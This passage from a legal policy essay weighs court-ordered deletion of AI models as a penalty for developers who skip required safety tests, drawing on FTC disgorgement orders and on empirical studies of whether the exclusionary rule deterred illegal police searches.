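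Exclusion has one practical advantage over all these alternatives, which is that the defendant nearly always asks for it. Amar calls the defendant the worst kind of stand-in for the public, since he cares only about his own case, but the defendant does at least challenge the search. A regulator that wants a deletion order has to find the skipped test and build the case itself, which is much the same work it would do to impose a fine. The best practical argument for exclusion therefore gives little support to deletion.

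The choice between deletion and fines then depends heavily on which penalty officials would actually use. Slobogin's point about judges is relevant here, because officials have a reason not to find a breach if doing so means destroying a model that millions of people rely on.

Lawmakers can combine deletion with other penalties. Gold (2009), in *Exclusion or Damages*, points out that damages large enough to change a police department would also drain its budget, so the department might catch fewer criminals. He therefore doubts that damages would burden the public less than excluding evidence does, and supports using both. For AI, a law could fine a developer for a first skipped test and require deletion only if the developer pays the fine and keeps using the untested model.

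## The case for a narrower remedy, or for reasons other than deterrence

In 2019 the FTC issued its first model-deletion order, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had to destroy any algorithm that "originated, in whole or in part" from data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users. Later orders have used similar wording. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because the developer must delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

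He thinks the rule was probably reasonable in the early cases. Cambridge Analytica had gathered data on tens of millions of people to build its targeting tools, so the tools owed most of their value to the deception. Large language models are different because any one work is a tiny share of their training data. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million, or 0.000009% of that. If using Shakespeare, or even a single 500-word blog post, had turned out to be illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy a model that people mostly use for other things, such as writing code or translating.

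The FTC's wording doesn't require anyone to estimate what the developer gained from the wrong, even though the remedy's other name, algorithmic disgorgement, suggests that it only takes back a gain. In ordinary disgorgement, a court takes the net profit from the wrong, and the claimant has to offer at least a reasonable estimate of that profit.

Wilf-Townsend accepts one argument supporters may make, that a penalty should be harsh when most offenders escape. If regulators catch one offender in five, they can justify a penalty of five times the harm. But the cost of deletion depends on what the model is worth, which may bear no relation to any multiple of the harm. He expects a deletion rule to discourage investment in useful models, since developers often can't trace the origin of everything in a huge dataset. It would also let anyone with a small claim threaten a company's main asset and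 demand a large settlement. Private plaintiffs have little reason to refrain from this, though a public agency might.

### Weighing one large model

No statute sets out when a court should order deletion, so Wilf-Townsend builds a test from the principles judges already use for injunctions. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on 13 trillion tokens, some of them bought from suppliers. One supplier included 10,000 novels that it had no right to copy or sell. At 100,000 words each, the novels come to about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the total. The novelists win their case and ask for deletion.

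The judge would first roughly estimate how much of the model's value came from the novels. Good prose may teach a model more than the same quantity of web text, but these novels probably account for little of a general-purpose model's value. If the developer had instead built a fiction-writing tool mostly from the novels, the judge could order deletion at this point.

The judge would then ask how culpable the developer was. If the supplier had assured the developer that the books were licensed, and the developer had no reason to doubt this, that would count against deletion. If the developer's managers knew that the books were pirated, the judge could order deletion even though the loss would far exceed the gain. Repeated violations would also count in favor of deletion. Wilf-Townsend cites the FTC's allegation that Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it was failing to delete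 location data as customers had asked, and never fixed the problem.

He next considers the balance of hardships, borrowing from cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. The novelists are in a similar position to that neighbour if the model only writes a little better for having trained on their books. Their case is stronger if users can get whole chapters out of it. Courts also start with some bias against whoever broke the law, and they sometimes make owners tear buildings down.

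The judge would also consider milder orders. The developer could filter long passages from the novels out of the model's outputs, train the model further so that it seldom produces them, or pay a fee whenever an output is too similar to one. Determined users get around filters, and someone has to decide how much similarity triggers the fee. But if the developer acted in good faith, some mixture of filtering and payment would probably be enough, and the developer would keep the model.

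Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell in 2025, objects that estimating the value of the unlawful data could undo a central benefit of deletion, which is that it requires no such estimate. The estimate is easy for the novels but harder when a company trains a general model further on a small specialised collection. Thomson Reuters, for instance, adapted GPT-4 into a legal assistant using about 30,000 legal questions, a tiny amount of data that may account for much of the product's value.

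The test gives a stranger result for a skipped safety step. None of the model's value comes from having skipped the step, so deletion will always look disproportionate. The case for deletion then depends on culpability and danger. Culpability may be easy to show, since a developer usually knows whether it ran a required safety test. But a judge can nearly always choose a milder order, such as requiring the developer to run the safety test now. A judge who followed Wilf-Townsend would probably order that and perhaps a payment. That remedy is fairer than deletion, but it is a much weaker threat to developers.

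### Deletion for how a model was made, or for what it does

Christina Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators and litigants use one name for two remedies. Data-based deletion targets a model because its developer obtained the training data unlawfully, whatever the model does, while use-based deletion targets a model because it causes harm, even if the developer obtained all the data lawfully. Lee traces data-based deletion to the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, which she also finds in the exclusionary rule. She compares use-based deletion to a product recall. A mother who blamed Character.AI for her son's suicide asked for deletion on both grounds, alleging that the company had trained its models on his personal data and that its chatbot was dangerous.

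A developer that skips a required safety test does wrong before anyone is hurt, but regulators require the test because of the harm the model might cause in use.

Lee thinks deletion often fails as a remedy, and Rite Aid is her main example. The FTC's complaint was largely about how the pharmacy chain used face recognition. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair", and stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl after another false match. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The order's deletion requirement covered customers' photos and any models derived from them, but not the system Rite Aid had obtained from outside suppliers. Because Rite Aid did not develop models, Lee concludes that this requirement did not hurt the company. She adds that even a perfectly accurate system would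 have done harm if staff had overreacted to its alerts in the same way.

The penalty can also fall on the wrong company. If a supplier lies about where its data came from, the developer that believed the lie loses its model and the supplier loses nothing. This objection is weaker when a developer skips a safety step, such as a test, because that developer normally owns the model it would lose.

Lee finds use-based deletion more convincing for a tool like the one Amazon built to screen job applicants. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers corrected that, but they couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had no purpose besides screening applicants, and Amazon scrapped it.

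### Keeping courts out of the wrong

Some defenders of the exclusionary rule would keep it even if it had never deterred an illegal search. Ruth Grant writes in *The Exclusionary Rule and the Meaning of Separation of Powers* (1991) that "empirical studies are irrelevant" to whether courts should exclude evidence. She agrees that judges must balance privacy against law enforcement when they decide which searches are unreasonable, but sees nothing left to balance once they have found that a search violated the Constitution. She argues that the government needs both the police and the courts to punish anyone, so a court that relies on the results of an illegal search helps to complete the violation. Thomas Clancy, in *The Fourth Amendment's Exclusionary Rule as a Constitutional Right* (2013), also rejects deterrence as the basis for the rule. He argues that a constitutional right must come with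 a remedy, and that the person whose rights the police violated is entitled to have the evidence excluded.

Clancy draws on *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal officials had illegally seized and copied a company's papers. A court made them return the originals, and the government then used what it had learned to demand the same papers by subpoena. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, with Justice Holmes writing that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". Similarly, a company that deletes unlawfully collected photographs but keeps the model it trained on them gives up the originals while keeping what it got from them.

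Opponents reply that the wrong ended with the search, and that a court does no further wrong by hearing reliable evidence. Judicial integrity is also easier to set aside than a constitutional right because, as Grant points out, it is only a policy, which judges can weigh against the need to catch criminals.

Judicial integrity is a poor reason for deleting models. A criminal court that admits tainted evidence uses it to convict, whereas a court that refuses to order deletion does not use the model. The argument would fit better if a government agency wanted to buy a model whose developer had skipped a required test. Even then, it would support only a ban on government purchases, and the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

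### Taking back an unfair lead

The principle that wrongdoers should not keep their gains applies more directly to private companies. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and buys a property now worth $150,000. A court may give the employer the whole property rather than just the $100,000, but nobody has to demolish it.

*Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Yangzi Li and Jyh-An Lee, 2026) proposes applying this idea to training data, so that the developer would pay over what it gained from using the data. American courts often dismiss unjust enrichment claims because copyright law already covers the copying, while English law allows both unjust enrichment and copyright claims. In *Millette v. OpenAI*, filed in 2024, the plaintiff tried to avoid the problem by suing for unjust enrichment alone.

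A developer that skips a test gains mostly time, and there is no data owner to repay. Fairness to rivals that ran the test would support taking the model off the market for about as long as the developer saved, and taking the profit from the extra weeks of sales. This may not be enough if the customers it won in those weeks stay, but that would justify a longer suspension or a larger payment. It would justify destroying the model only if nothing milder could remove the developer's lead.

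In a 2023 Lawfare article opposing the remedy, Jeremy Straub proposed making the algorithms and data public instead of destroying them. This would take away the wrongdoer's exclusive advantage without wasting the work. But releasing a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities would be very risky.

### Removing a dangerous model

The best reason for withdrawing a dangerous model that does not depend on deterrence is that withdrawal protects the public even if no other developer takes notice. The recall of Takata's airbags, which injured and sometimes killed people when they ruptured, affected more than 42 million vehicles in the United States and began before regulators had found the cause. They did not have to show that anyone had broken a rule, because the harm was reason enough. The European Union's AI Act also provides for withdrawing and recalling AI systems.

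A remedy based on danger applies whether or not there was a breach. A developer could therefore lose a model that later proved dangerous despite having run every test, or keep a harmless one after running none. Skipping a test matters because nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. That supports suspending the model until the developer has tested it, and deleting it only if it fails and no repair works. Lee notes that recalls follow a similar progression, from warnings and minor repairs to refunds and removal from sale.

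Regulators usually wait for a pattern of failures before they order a recall. They treated the first Takata airbag rupture as an anomaly and did not act. Waiting would be reckless with a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic. Lee accepts, in a passage Kaminski quotes, that deletion may be justified when the potential harm is great enough.

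### Customers who did nothing wrong

Many companies build their products on the same few models. Lee imagines a résumé screener that discriminates against women and an unrelated company's email summariser, both running on one language model. If a court orders the developer to delete the model because of the résumé screener, the email summariser stops working too. A customer that adapted the model with written instructions can probably switch to another one easily, but a customer that trained its own version may face a large bill. It can be hard even to find out who depends on a model. Engineers sometimes switch a service off briefly to see who complains.

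A regulator could reduce this harm by giving customers notice, or by requiring a repair that doesn't affect other uses. Courts may get better at designing such orders. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) draws on nearly 100 earlier remedies to help courts choose new ones, including for harms from AI chatbots.

However, if courts always spared a model when discarding it would harm customers, a developer that had skipped a test would have a reason to sign up as many customers as possible before anyone found out. A court could avoid this by making the developer pay its customers' switching costs, if the developer had the money. The people a dangerous model might injure are also as innocent as its customers, and most of them never chose to rely on it.

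## What studies of police behaviour found

Hardly anyone had tried to collect statistics on the exclusionary rule by 1960, when Justice Stewart doubted that anyone could assemble conclusive ones. In 1949, Justice Murphy had written to the police of 38 large cities asking how they trained officers in search and seizure law. Departments in states with the rule reported better training, and he took this as proof that the rule worked. Oaks objects that Murphy received 26 replies and described only eleven of them. Better training is also not enough to show that the rule worked, since a trained officer can still search illegally.

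Researchers had a better opportunity after *Mapp* in June 1961, because only about half the states had to change their practice. In 1963 Stuart Nagel sent a questionnaire to 250 police chiefs, prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and civil liberties officials, and 113 answered. Of the respondents in states that had just adopted the rule, 75% thought the police were following the law on searches more closely than in 1960. In states that already had the rule, 57% thought the same, so *Mapp* can explain only part of the improvement they saw. Many respondents were also judging their own work.

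### Suppression motions in Chicago

When a defence lawyer asks a judge to suppress evidence, the court records the motion and the ruling. Law students counted these motions for 1950 in the branch of Chicago's municipal court that handled gambling, narcotics and some weapons cases. Oaks repeated the count for the same kinds of cases on twelve sample days in 1969. The table gives the share of all defendants who won such a motion.

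| Charge | 1950 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 76% | 45% |
| Narcotics | 19% | 33% |
| Carrying a concealed weapon | 25% | 24% |

In gambling cases, a successful motion to suppress evidence ended the prosecution, so three out of four people whom the Chicago police charged with gambling in 1950 went free because of how the police had searched them. Oaks thought a police force that took the law seriously could have lost only a small fraction of its cases this way.

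Illinois had adopted the rule in 1924, so these figures show that many illegal searches continued under it, but not how many there would have been without it. The changes between 1950 and 1969 are also hard to interpret. The fall in the figures for gambling cases might mean that officers were slowly learning, but the figures for narcotics cases rose, and narcotics policing had changed greatly. The court saw 288 narcotics defendants in the whole of 1950, and 457 on the twelve sample days alone in 1969.

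Oaks found much lower rates in Washington, D.C., where 4% of defendants in narcotics felonies and 1% in weapons felonies won a motion to suppress. Prosecutors there reviewed each case before it reached a judge and dropped some that they expected to lose, whereas in Chicago the police filed their charges directly. The share of successful motions therefore depends on prosecutors and judges as well as on the police, so the lower rates do not mean that Washington's police behaved better.

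James Spiotto, who had worked with Oaks as a law student, added figures for 1971. In *Search and Seizure* (Spiotto, 1973) he concluded that the exclusionary rule had little effect on how the Chicago police collected evidence. He reasoned that if the rule deterred illegal searches, defendants would file fewer motions to suppress evidence over time, but in narcotics and weapons cases they were filing more. Judges granted 87% of the motions in his 1969 sample and 77% in 1971.

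But the number of motions also depends on defence lawyers. During the 1960s more defendants got competent public defenders, many of whom filed a motion almost automatically. The Supreme Court was also ruling more kinds of search illegal, so officers could have lost more cases without changing their habits.

Bradley Canon, a political scientist, suspected that Chicago was unusual. For *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?* (Canon, 1974), he asked prosecutors and public defenders in America's larger cities how often judges granted motions to suppress evidence, and got estimates for 65 cities. Judges granted 10% of motions or fewer in 39 of them, and more than a quarter in only six. Chicago's judges had long been known for granting such motions, and some people alleged that the city's police carried out vice raids in ways that ensured the motions would succeed.

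Canon's survey shows that nobody should generalise from Chicago, but a low rate of successful motions is weak evidence that the police obey the law. Fewer than half of the offices he wrote to replied, and those that did gave impressions rather than counts. Judges may also refuse motions they ought to grant. Ten of the 24 public defenders who described their local judges said the judges would deny a motion unless the case for it was overwhelming.

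### Arrests and seizures before and after Mapp

Ohio had no exclusionary rule until *Mapp*, so Oaks could compare police behaviour in Cincinnati before and after the decision. Because he had no count of illegal searches, he looked at arrests and seizures instead. If officers stopped making illegal searches, they should have made fewer arrests for crimes that they usually discover by searching, and seized less contraband.

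*Mapp* had no discernible effect on arrests for narcotics and weapons offences between 1956 and 1967, or on the number of guns, knives and drugs that officers seized in the eighteen months before and after the ruling. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year before *Mapp* to 308 afterwards, but the vice squad had been cutting back its gambling raids since 1959, two years before the decision.

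Cincinnati's property records separated items officers seized as evidence from items they only confiscated. Confiscations of cards and dice fell from an average of 127 per half-year to 23. Oaks thought the rule might have contributed, although this decline too had begun earlier. But the rule gave officers little direct reason to stop these confiscations, because they had never meant to use the cards and dice in court.

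Oaks also looked at how much stolen property police recovered, because officers had told him they often had to break the search rules to recover it. The share recovered in Cincinnati did not drop when *Mapp* was decided, but it drifted down from 1963 to 1967, while the share rose in Toronto, where courts had no exclusionary rule. Oaks acknowledged that the decline could be a slow effect of the decision.

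Oaks drew no firm conclusion from these figures, but some of his readers were less careful. Chief Justice Burger cited the article in a 1971 dissent that called the rule practically ineffective, and later critics used it the same way.

Canon objected that one city was too small a sample, and collected arrest figures for fourteen cities that he classed as having had no rule before *Mapp*. In five of them, including Cincinnati, Boston and New York, he saw little response. In others arrests fell, and gambling arrests fell in eleven of the fourteen. His most dramatic example was Baltimore, where he thought it hard to blame the drop on much besides the exclusionary rule:

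| Arrests in Baltimore | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen property | 488 | 294 | 274 |
| Weapons | 1,559 | 936 | 1,031 |
| Narcotics | 502 | 221 | 275 |
| Gambling | 623 | 345 | 467 |

The dates make this doubtful. The Supreme Court decided *Mapp* in the second half of June 1961. If Baltimore's police had kept making narcotics arrests at the 1960 rate until then, they would have made more by the end of June than they made in all of 1961. Unless the city counted its years differently, the fall must have started before the decision. *Mapp* also changed less in Baltimore than in Cincinnati, because Maryland already had a partial exclusionary rule, according to Oaks's list of the states.

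The fall in gambling arrests across eleven cities is more impressive, and Canon doubted that local causes could explain it. But police across the country may have been losing interest in gambling, and Canon had no figures from cities that already had the rule to show whether arrests fell there too. He claimed only that the arrest figures did not support the view that the rule had no effect, which is fair.

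### Search warrants

The clearest sign of a response to *Mapp* is the number of search warrants, because an officer who can use whatever he finds has little reason to ask a judge for permission. Michael Ban, another political scientist, counted search warrants in the records of two cities that had no exclusionary rule before the decision, and Canon reprints his figures.

| Period | Warrants in Cincinnati | Warrants in Boston |
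|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 | 176 |
| 1959 | 0 | 186 |
| 1960 | 7 | 267 |
| January to May 1961 | 3 | 150 |
| June to December 1961 | 25 | 538 |
| 1962 | 38 | 834 |
| 1963 | 100 | 940 |
| 1964 | 113 | 574 |
| 1965 | 89 | 560 |

Boston's police obtained 30 warrants a month in the first five months of 1961 and 77 a month in the rest of the year. It is hard to think of anything but *Mapp* that would have caused so sudden a jump in both cities at once. As with the retraining of New York's police, the change followed a new penalty for breaking existing limits on searches.

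This is good evidence that the police responded, but it does not show how much. Cincinnati's police still obtained only about two warrants a week at the peak, and Boston's number fell by two-fifths after 1963. Ban concluded from his records and interviews that the rule had worked unevenly in Boston and hardly at all in Cincinnati. He blamed Cincinnati's close-knit political machine, which let police, prosecutors and judges disregard the Supreme Court together. A warrant also shows only that officers made one search with permission. Canon points out that the share of searches with a warrant can rise while the number of illegal searches stays the same.

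He argued that studies of the early 1960s would in any case miss much of the effect, because people change their habits slowly. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, for example, would have looked like a failure in 1956. His own survey found that warrants had become far more common by the early 1970s. The number rose from 45 in 1968 to 1,657 in 1972 in Detroit, and from 207 to 999 in Los Angeles, although part of Detroit's rise came from more complete records.

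When Canon asked officials to explain this increase since 1967–68, they attributed 55% of it on average to the growth in narcotics offences and 24% to court rulings. He replied that more drug crime explains why the police searched more, but not why they got warrants. This is reasonable, although better training and more cooperative judges could also have made officers more willing to apply for them.

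Officials mentioned *Chimel v. California* (1969) more often than any other ruling. Police had habitually searched the whole house after arresting someone at home, and *Chimel* limited the search to the area within the arrested person's reach. Canon found that 28% of departments had a policy of following that limit a year or two before the decision, and 85% did by 1973. *Chimel* changed which searches were illegal but not the penalty, so this increase cannot isolate the effect of excluding evidence. It does suggest that departments paid attention to a ruling when they would lose evidence by ignoring it. However, Canon relied on what departments told him about their policies, and officers may not have followed those policies.

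### Drugs that fell to the ground

Students at Columbia Law School carried out what Oaks considered the most significant study of *Mapp*'s effects. They read the arrest reports in New York City's misdemeanour narcotics cases from a six-month period before the decision and the same six months a year later, and noted how each officer said he had found the drugs.

Arrests by the Narcotics Bureau, a small specialist unit, fell by half, from 1,468 to 726. Its officers reported that the drugs had been hidden on the suspect's body or in his clothes in 35% of arrests (about 510) before *Mapp*, and in only 3% (about 20) afterwards. The students took this to mean that the unit had been searching people's pockets without legal grounds and had largely stopped.

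Officers on uniformed patrol, by contrast, made slightly more arrests than before but described them differently. The share of reports in which officers said the suspect had dropped the drugs, or was holding them in plain sight, rose from 28% to 40%. An officer who sees drugs in the open needs no search to find them, so a story of this kind makes the arrest legal. The judges and prosecutors the students interviewed doubted that the police had reformed much, and thought officers were inventing these stories. Lawyers came to call these cases "dropsy" cases.

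Oaks reports a more innocent explanation from police and prosecutors. An officer without a warrant may rush at a suspect in the hope that he panics and throws his drugs away. If that is what happened, the rule did change how officers behaved, but it didn't stop them from confronting people without a warrant. Nobody could tell from the reports alone how many of the stories were true.

The Narcotics Bureau's figures are harder to explain as lies. The share of its arrests in which officers reported dropped drugs also rose, from 17% to 43%, but because total arrests had halved, the number of such arrests rose only from about 250 to about 310. Arrests for hidden drugs fell by roughly 490, and officers could have reported at most a small part of these as dropped drugs instead. The figures don't show whether the unit stopped searching these people or only stopped arresting them. Oaks points out,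 in discussing other seizures, that an officer who finds drugs he cannot use in court may pocket or destroy them and let the suspect go.

However common the lies were, they are evidence about officers' incentives. In the case that led California to adopt the rule in 1955, Los Angeles officers had openly described breaking windows and kicking in doors without a warrant. They had nothing to lose by admitting it. Officers who later lied about their searches evidently cared about losing the evidence, but found it easier to keep it by lying than by obeying the law. The lawyer Martin Garbus, whom Canon quotes, wrote that New York's police respected the rule for a while and then "made a great discovery", which was lying.

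### Asking officers about the law

In *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, Orfield (1987) tested the objection that losing evidence does not affect officers personally. He interviewed about two dozen narcotics officers in Chicago, the city where Oaks and Spiotto had found their worst figures. The officers said they attended suppression hearings and were embarrassed when they lost. They experienced the loss of a conviction as a punishment, and they learned from the narcotics courts what the law required. Both the police department and the prosecutor's office had set up procedures to check whether searches were legal.

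This is the most direct evidence that losing the gain can affect the person who broke the rule. But the interviews covered a few specialists who testified often, cared about convictions and had reason to present themselves as law-abiding. Orfield had no comparison group and did not observe any searches.

He later questioned judges, prosecutors and public defenders in Chicago's felony courts, and published the results in 1992. They generally agreed that the rule made officers more careful. They also thought officers often lied to get around it, with estimates ranging from 20% to 50% of the cases in which a defendant challenged a search. They said judges were reluctant to exclude evidence in "heater" cases, the serious ones that attract publicity. If officers know this, the rule deters them least in the cases where they most want the evidence.

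An officer also has to know that a search is illegal before any threat can deter him from making it. Heffernan and Lovely (1991), in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, studied police officers' understanding of search and seizure rules separately from their willingness to break the rules they understood. They found that officers frequently misjudged what the law allowed, and that a minority would go ahead with a search they believed to be illegal.

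A bigger penalty might deter an officer who knowingly breaks the rule, but it will not deter one who sincerely thinks his search is legal, unless it leads his department to train him better. This distinction also matters for judging the earlier studies, because when a Chicago judge threw out evidence, the file did not record whether the officer had knowingly broken the rule or made a mistake.

### Searches that no court sees

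Nearly all these studies are limited because nobody knows the number of illegal searches, which would be the best measure of the rule's effect. Courts see only the illegal searches that turned something up, as Justice Jackson noted, and officers often keep no record of the others. Court records therefore cover a small and unrepresentative part of the total.

Court records can understate how much a rule reduces illegal searches. Suppose a city's police illegally search 1,000 people a year, find something on 50 of them and bring all 50 to court. A new rule then persuades officers to give up half of these searches, and they drop the ones based on the weakest suspicion. If those 500 searches would have produced only five finds, the courts still see 45 cases. Illegal searches have fallen by half, but court cases have fallen by only a tenth.

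The error can also go in the opposite direction. If officers stop arresting the people they search illegally and just take what they find, the number of court cases will fall even though they search just as many people. Adding more court cases solves neither problem. *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987) used data from 2,759 Chicago criminal cases. This data is a good basis for estimating how much evidence prosecutors lose because of the rule, but it provides little information about the searches that never became cases.

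Researchers can ride along with the police instead of relying on data from the courts. Donald Black and Albert Reiss ran such a project in Boston, Chicago and Washington in the 1960s. According to Canon, their observers recorded a search in about a fifth of all encounters between police and citizens, and considered roughly a third of the searches unnecessary. The observers did not judge whether the searches were legal.

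In a 2004 study, Jon Gould and Stephen Mastrofski assessed whether 115 searches by patrol officers in a medium-sized American city were constitutional, using detailed accounts by observers who had accompanied the officers. They judged nearly a third of the searches unconstitutional. Almost none of those could have come to a judge's attention, because the officers generally let the person go.

This is a high rate of violation for officers who had worked under the exclusionary rule for their whole careers and knew they were being watched. However, it comes from one city and depends on the researchers' legal judgement in cases where lawyers might disagree. It also doesn't show how much the rule reduced violations, because there was no similar city without the rule for comparison, and the rate there might have been two-thirds rather than a third.

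A regulator would have the same difficulty judging a deletion rule from its own records, because a small number of deletion orders could mean either that developers were obeying the rule or that nobody was finding the breaches.

### What crime rates imply about the police

Police departments keep crime statistics even if they don't count illegal searches. *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (Atkins and Rubin, 2003) compared the 24 states that the Supreme Court forced to adopt the exclusionary rule in *Mapp* with the 24 that already had it. It found that crime rose significantly in the states forced to adopt the rule, with the largest effect in suburban cities.

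Their paper measures crime, but they explain the increase by a change in police behaviour. In their economic model, officers can search for evidence or use other methods that they consider less effective. Once courts exclude illegally obtained evidence, some searches are no longer worth making, so officers rely more on the less effective methods and crime goes up. If the police had ignored *Mapp*, crime would not have risen for this reason. Anyone who accepts both the result and the explanation therefore has to accept that the rule changed what officers did. Critics who say that the rule increases crime and also that the police ignore it need another explanation for the increase.

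The exclusionary rule might have raised crime without changing how officers searched, if courts freed more of the guilty people whom officers caught. Prosecutors would have had to lose many cases for this to happen, and researchers who have counted cases with excluded evidence have mostly found few. If the rule did raise crime, a change in police behaviour is therefore the more likely reason.

It is less certain that the rule raised crime. Comparing two groups of states accounts for anything that affected the whole country equally, which makes it better than studying Cincinnati or Baltimore alone, but it does not account for differences between the groups. By Oaks's list, the states that had to adopt the rule included New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts, all with large industrial cities, while California and Illinois were in the other group. Crime was rising in the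 1960s for many reasons, and if it would have risen faster in the first group anyway, the comparison would overstate *Mapp*'s effect. Differences in how carefully departments recorded crime could distort the comparison in the same way.

*Mapp* also affected the states that already had the rule, because after 1961 the Supreme Court increasingly decided for every state what counted as an illegal search. If this made officers in the comparison states more cautious too, Atkins and Rubin's method would understate the effect.

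Other evidence fits their explanation in some cities but not others. New York's Narcotics Bureau made far fewer arrests after *Mapp*, as expected if officers had given up a productive kind of search. But Cincinnati's police made about as many narcotics and weapons arrests as before. A more convincing test would follow searches, arrests and crime in the same cities, and check whether crime rose most where searches fell most.

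The result also does not show which searches the police gave up. Officers who fear losing evidence might avoid some legal searches as well as illegal ones. Dripps accepts that this could happen in theory, but concludes that the evidence does not suggest it is a significant problem. If he is right, and if *Mapp* did raise crime, then officers mainly gave up illegal searches that had been effective. The additional crime, like the lost evidence, would then be a consequence of the Fourth Amendment itself rather than of the exclusionary rule.

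### Which officers, and which searches

Specialist officers who wanted convictions and had time to plan seem to have responded most strongly to the rule. Orfield's interviews, the fall in arrests by New York's Narcotics Bureau and the jump in warrants in Boston all support this. The Columbia students suggested that the Bureau changed quickly because it was small and close-knit, which made it easy for commanders to retrain.

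Searches of homes probably changed more than searches on the street. Sarah Barlow, who helped to collect the Columbia data, found that after *Mapp*, officers less often reported seeing drugs in plain view inside private premises, which suggests that they were entering fewer premises. An officer who searches a man on the street can claim that the man dropped something, but it is harder to invent a reason for being in someone's bedroom. *Chimel*, too, led departments to change their policies on searching homes more than those on searching cars.

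The evidence of deterrence is weaker for patrol officers. In New York, the change in their reports was clearer than any change in their conduct. Gould and Mastrofski observed patrol officers making many illegal searches four decades after *Mapp*. Patrol officers act quickly, often without a supervisor, and may not know the law. Wayne LaFave found in a 1956–57 field study of Kansas, Michigan and Wisconsin, which Oaks cites, that they learned less from legal rules than from watching experienced colleagues. In some communities the police did not know of the relevant court decisions.

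Officers' compliance also depends on how important the case is. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick spent many weeks in 1962 and 1963 with one city's patrol officers, detectives and vice squad. He observed that officers complied with the rule more when they expected a big arrest, because then they cared about the conviction, and ignored it when they only wanted to inconvenience someone. Chicago's gambling raids are the extreme case, since the police could lose three-quarters of their prosecutions and carry on raiding.

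An AI laboratory resembles the Narcotics Bureau more than the patrol officer in most of these respects. A few senior people choose whether to run a safety test. They have weeks to decide and lawyers to advise them, and they usually want to keep and sell the model. The police evidence gives some reason to expect that the threat of losing the model would influence them. But the evidence also suggests that a laboratory determined to keep its model may find it easier to write a false test report than to run the test.

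## Whether the loss is likely and large enough, and who feels it

An officer who is considering an illegal search has a reason to hold back only if he expects to lose more than he gains. Cicchini, in *An economics perspective on the exclusionary rule and deterrence*, expresses this with a formula from the economics of crime. Call the benefit of the search B, the probability that a judge will exclude the evidence p, and the cost of that exclusion to the officer C. The officer will break the rule if B is greater than p × C. Cicchini thinks that p and C are both close to zero for the police, and concludes that the exclusionary rule cannot deter them. (He would keep it anyway, to protect the integrity of the courts and to give some redress to the person whose rights the police violated.)

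His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the jump in Boston's search warrants after *Mapp*. But the formula is useful, because the same two quantities determine whether a developer has reason to fear a deletion order.

### How often prosecutors lose a case

*Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, examined 2,804 cases that 38 federal prosecutors' offices handled in July and August 1978. Of the defendants whom these offices declined to prosecute, only 0.4% were turned down because of a problem with a search. Of those they did prosecute, 11% asked a judge to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment, and most of these requests failed.

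Officials who wanted to weaken the rule made its effect on prosecutions look much larger than it was. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Solicitor General, the federal government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, told the justices that the conviction rate fell from over 84% to about 50% when a judge granted a motion to suppress evidence. Davies points out in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)* (1983) that he didn't mention that judges had granted these motions in only 1.3% of prosecuted cases. The government had therefore lost at most 1% of its prosecutions this way.

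A 1982 study by the National Institute of Justice claimed that the exclusionary rule had a "major impact" on felony arrests in California. It suggested that prosecutors rejected 30% of drug arrests because of illegal searches. Davies put the figure at 2.4%, and at 0.8% for felony arrests of all kinds. In several calculations, the institute had divided by the number of arrests that ended in rejection or release instead of by all arrests. A group of former government advisers then told the Supreme Court that California rejected 71.5% of its drug felony cases, but that figure was the share of rejected arrests that involved drugs.

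Nardulli (1983), in *The Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule*, studied about 7,500 cases from nine counties in three states. Prosecutors lost 46 of them because evidence was excluded, including under the separate rules on confessions and identifications. Most of the 46 involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in jail. *Search Warrants, Motions to Suppress, and "Lost Cases"*, a 1991 study of warrants in seven cities, found that 21 defendants went free after a successful motion to suppress evidence, on charges such as possessing cocaine or less than an ounce of marijuana.

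| Study | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | Federal prosecutions in which a judge granted a motion | 1.3% |
| Davies | California felony arrests lost at any stage because of an illegal search | 2.35% (a high estimate) |
| Nardulli, 1983 | Cases in nine counties in which a judge excluded physical evidence | 0.69% |
| Nardulli, 1987 | The comparable figure for Chicago | 1.77% |
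| Seven-city study | Defendants in warrant cases who went free | 1.5% |

These rates are good evidence that the rule frees few criminals, but not that p is small, because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which the police did nothing illegal. Suppose officers search illegally in 5% of cases and judges exclude the evidence in half of those. Prosecutors would then lose at most 2.5% of their cases because of the rule, even though an officer who searched illegally would have a 50% chance of losing the evidence.

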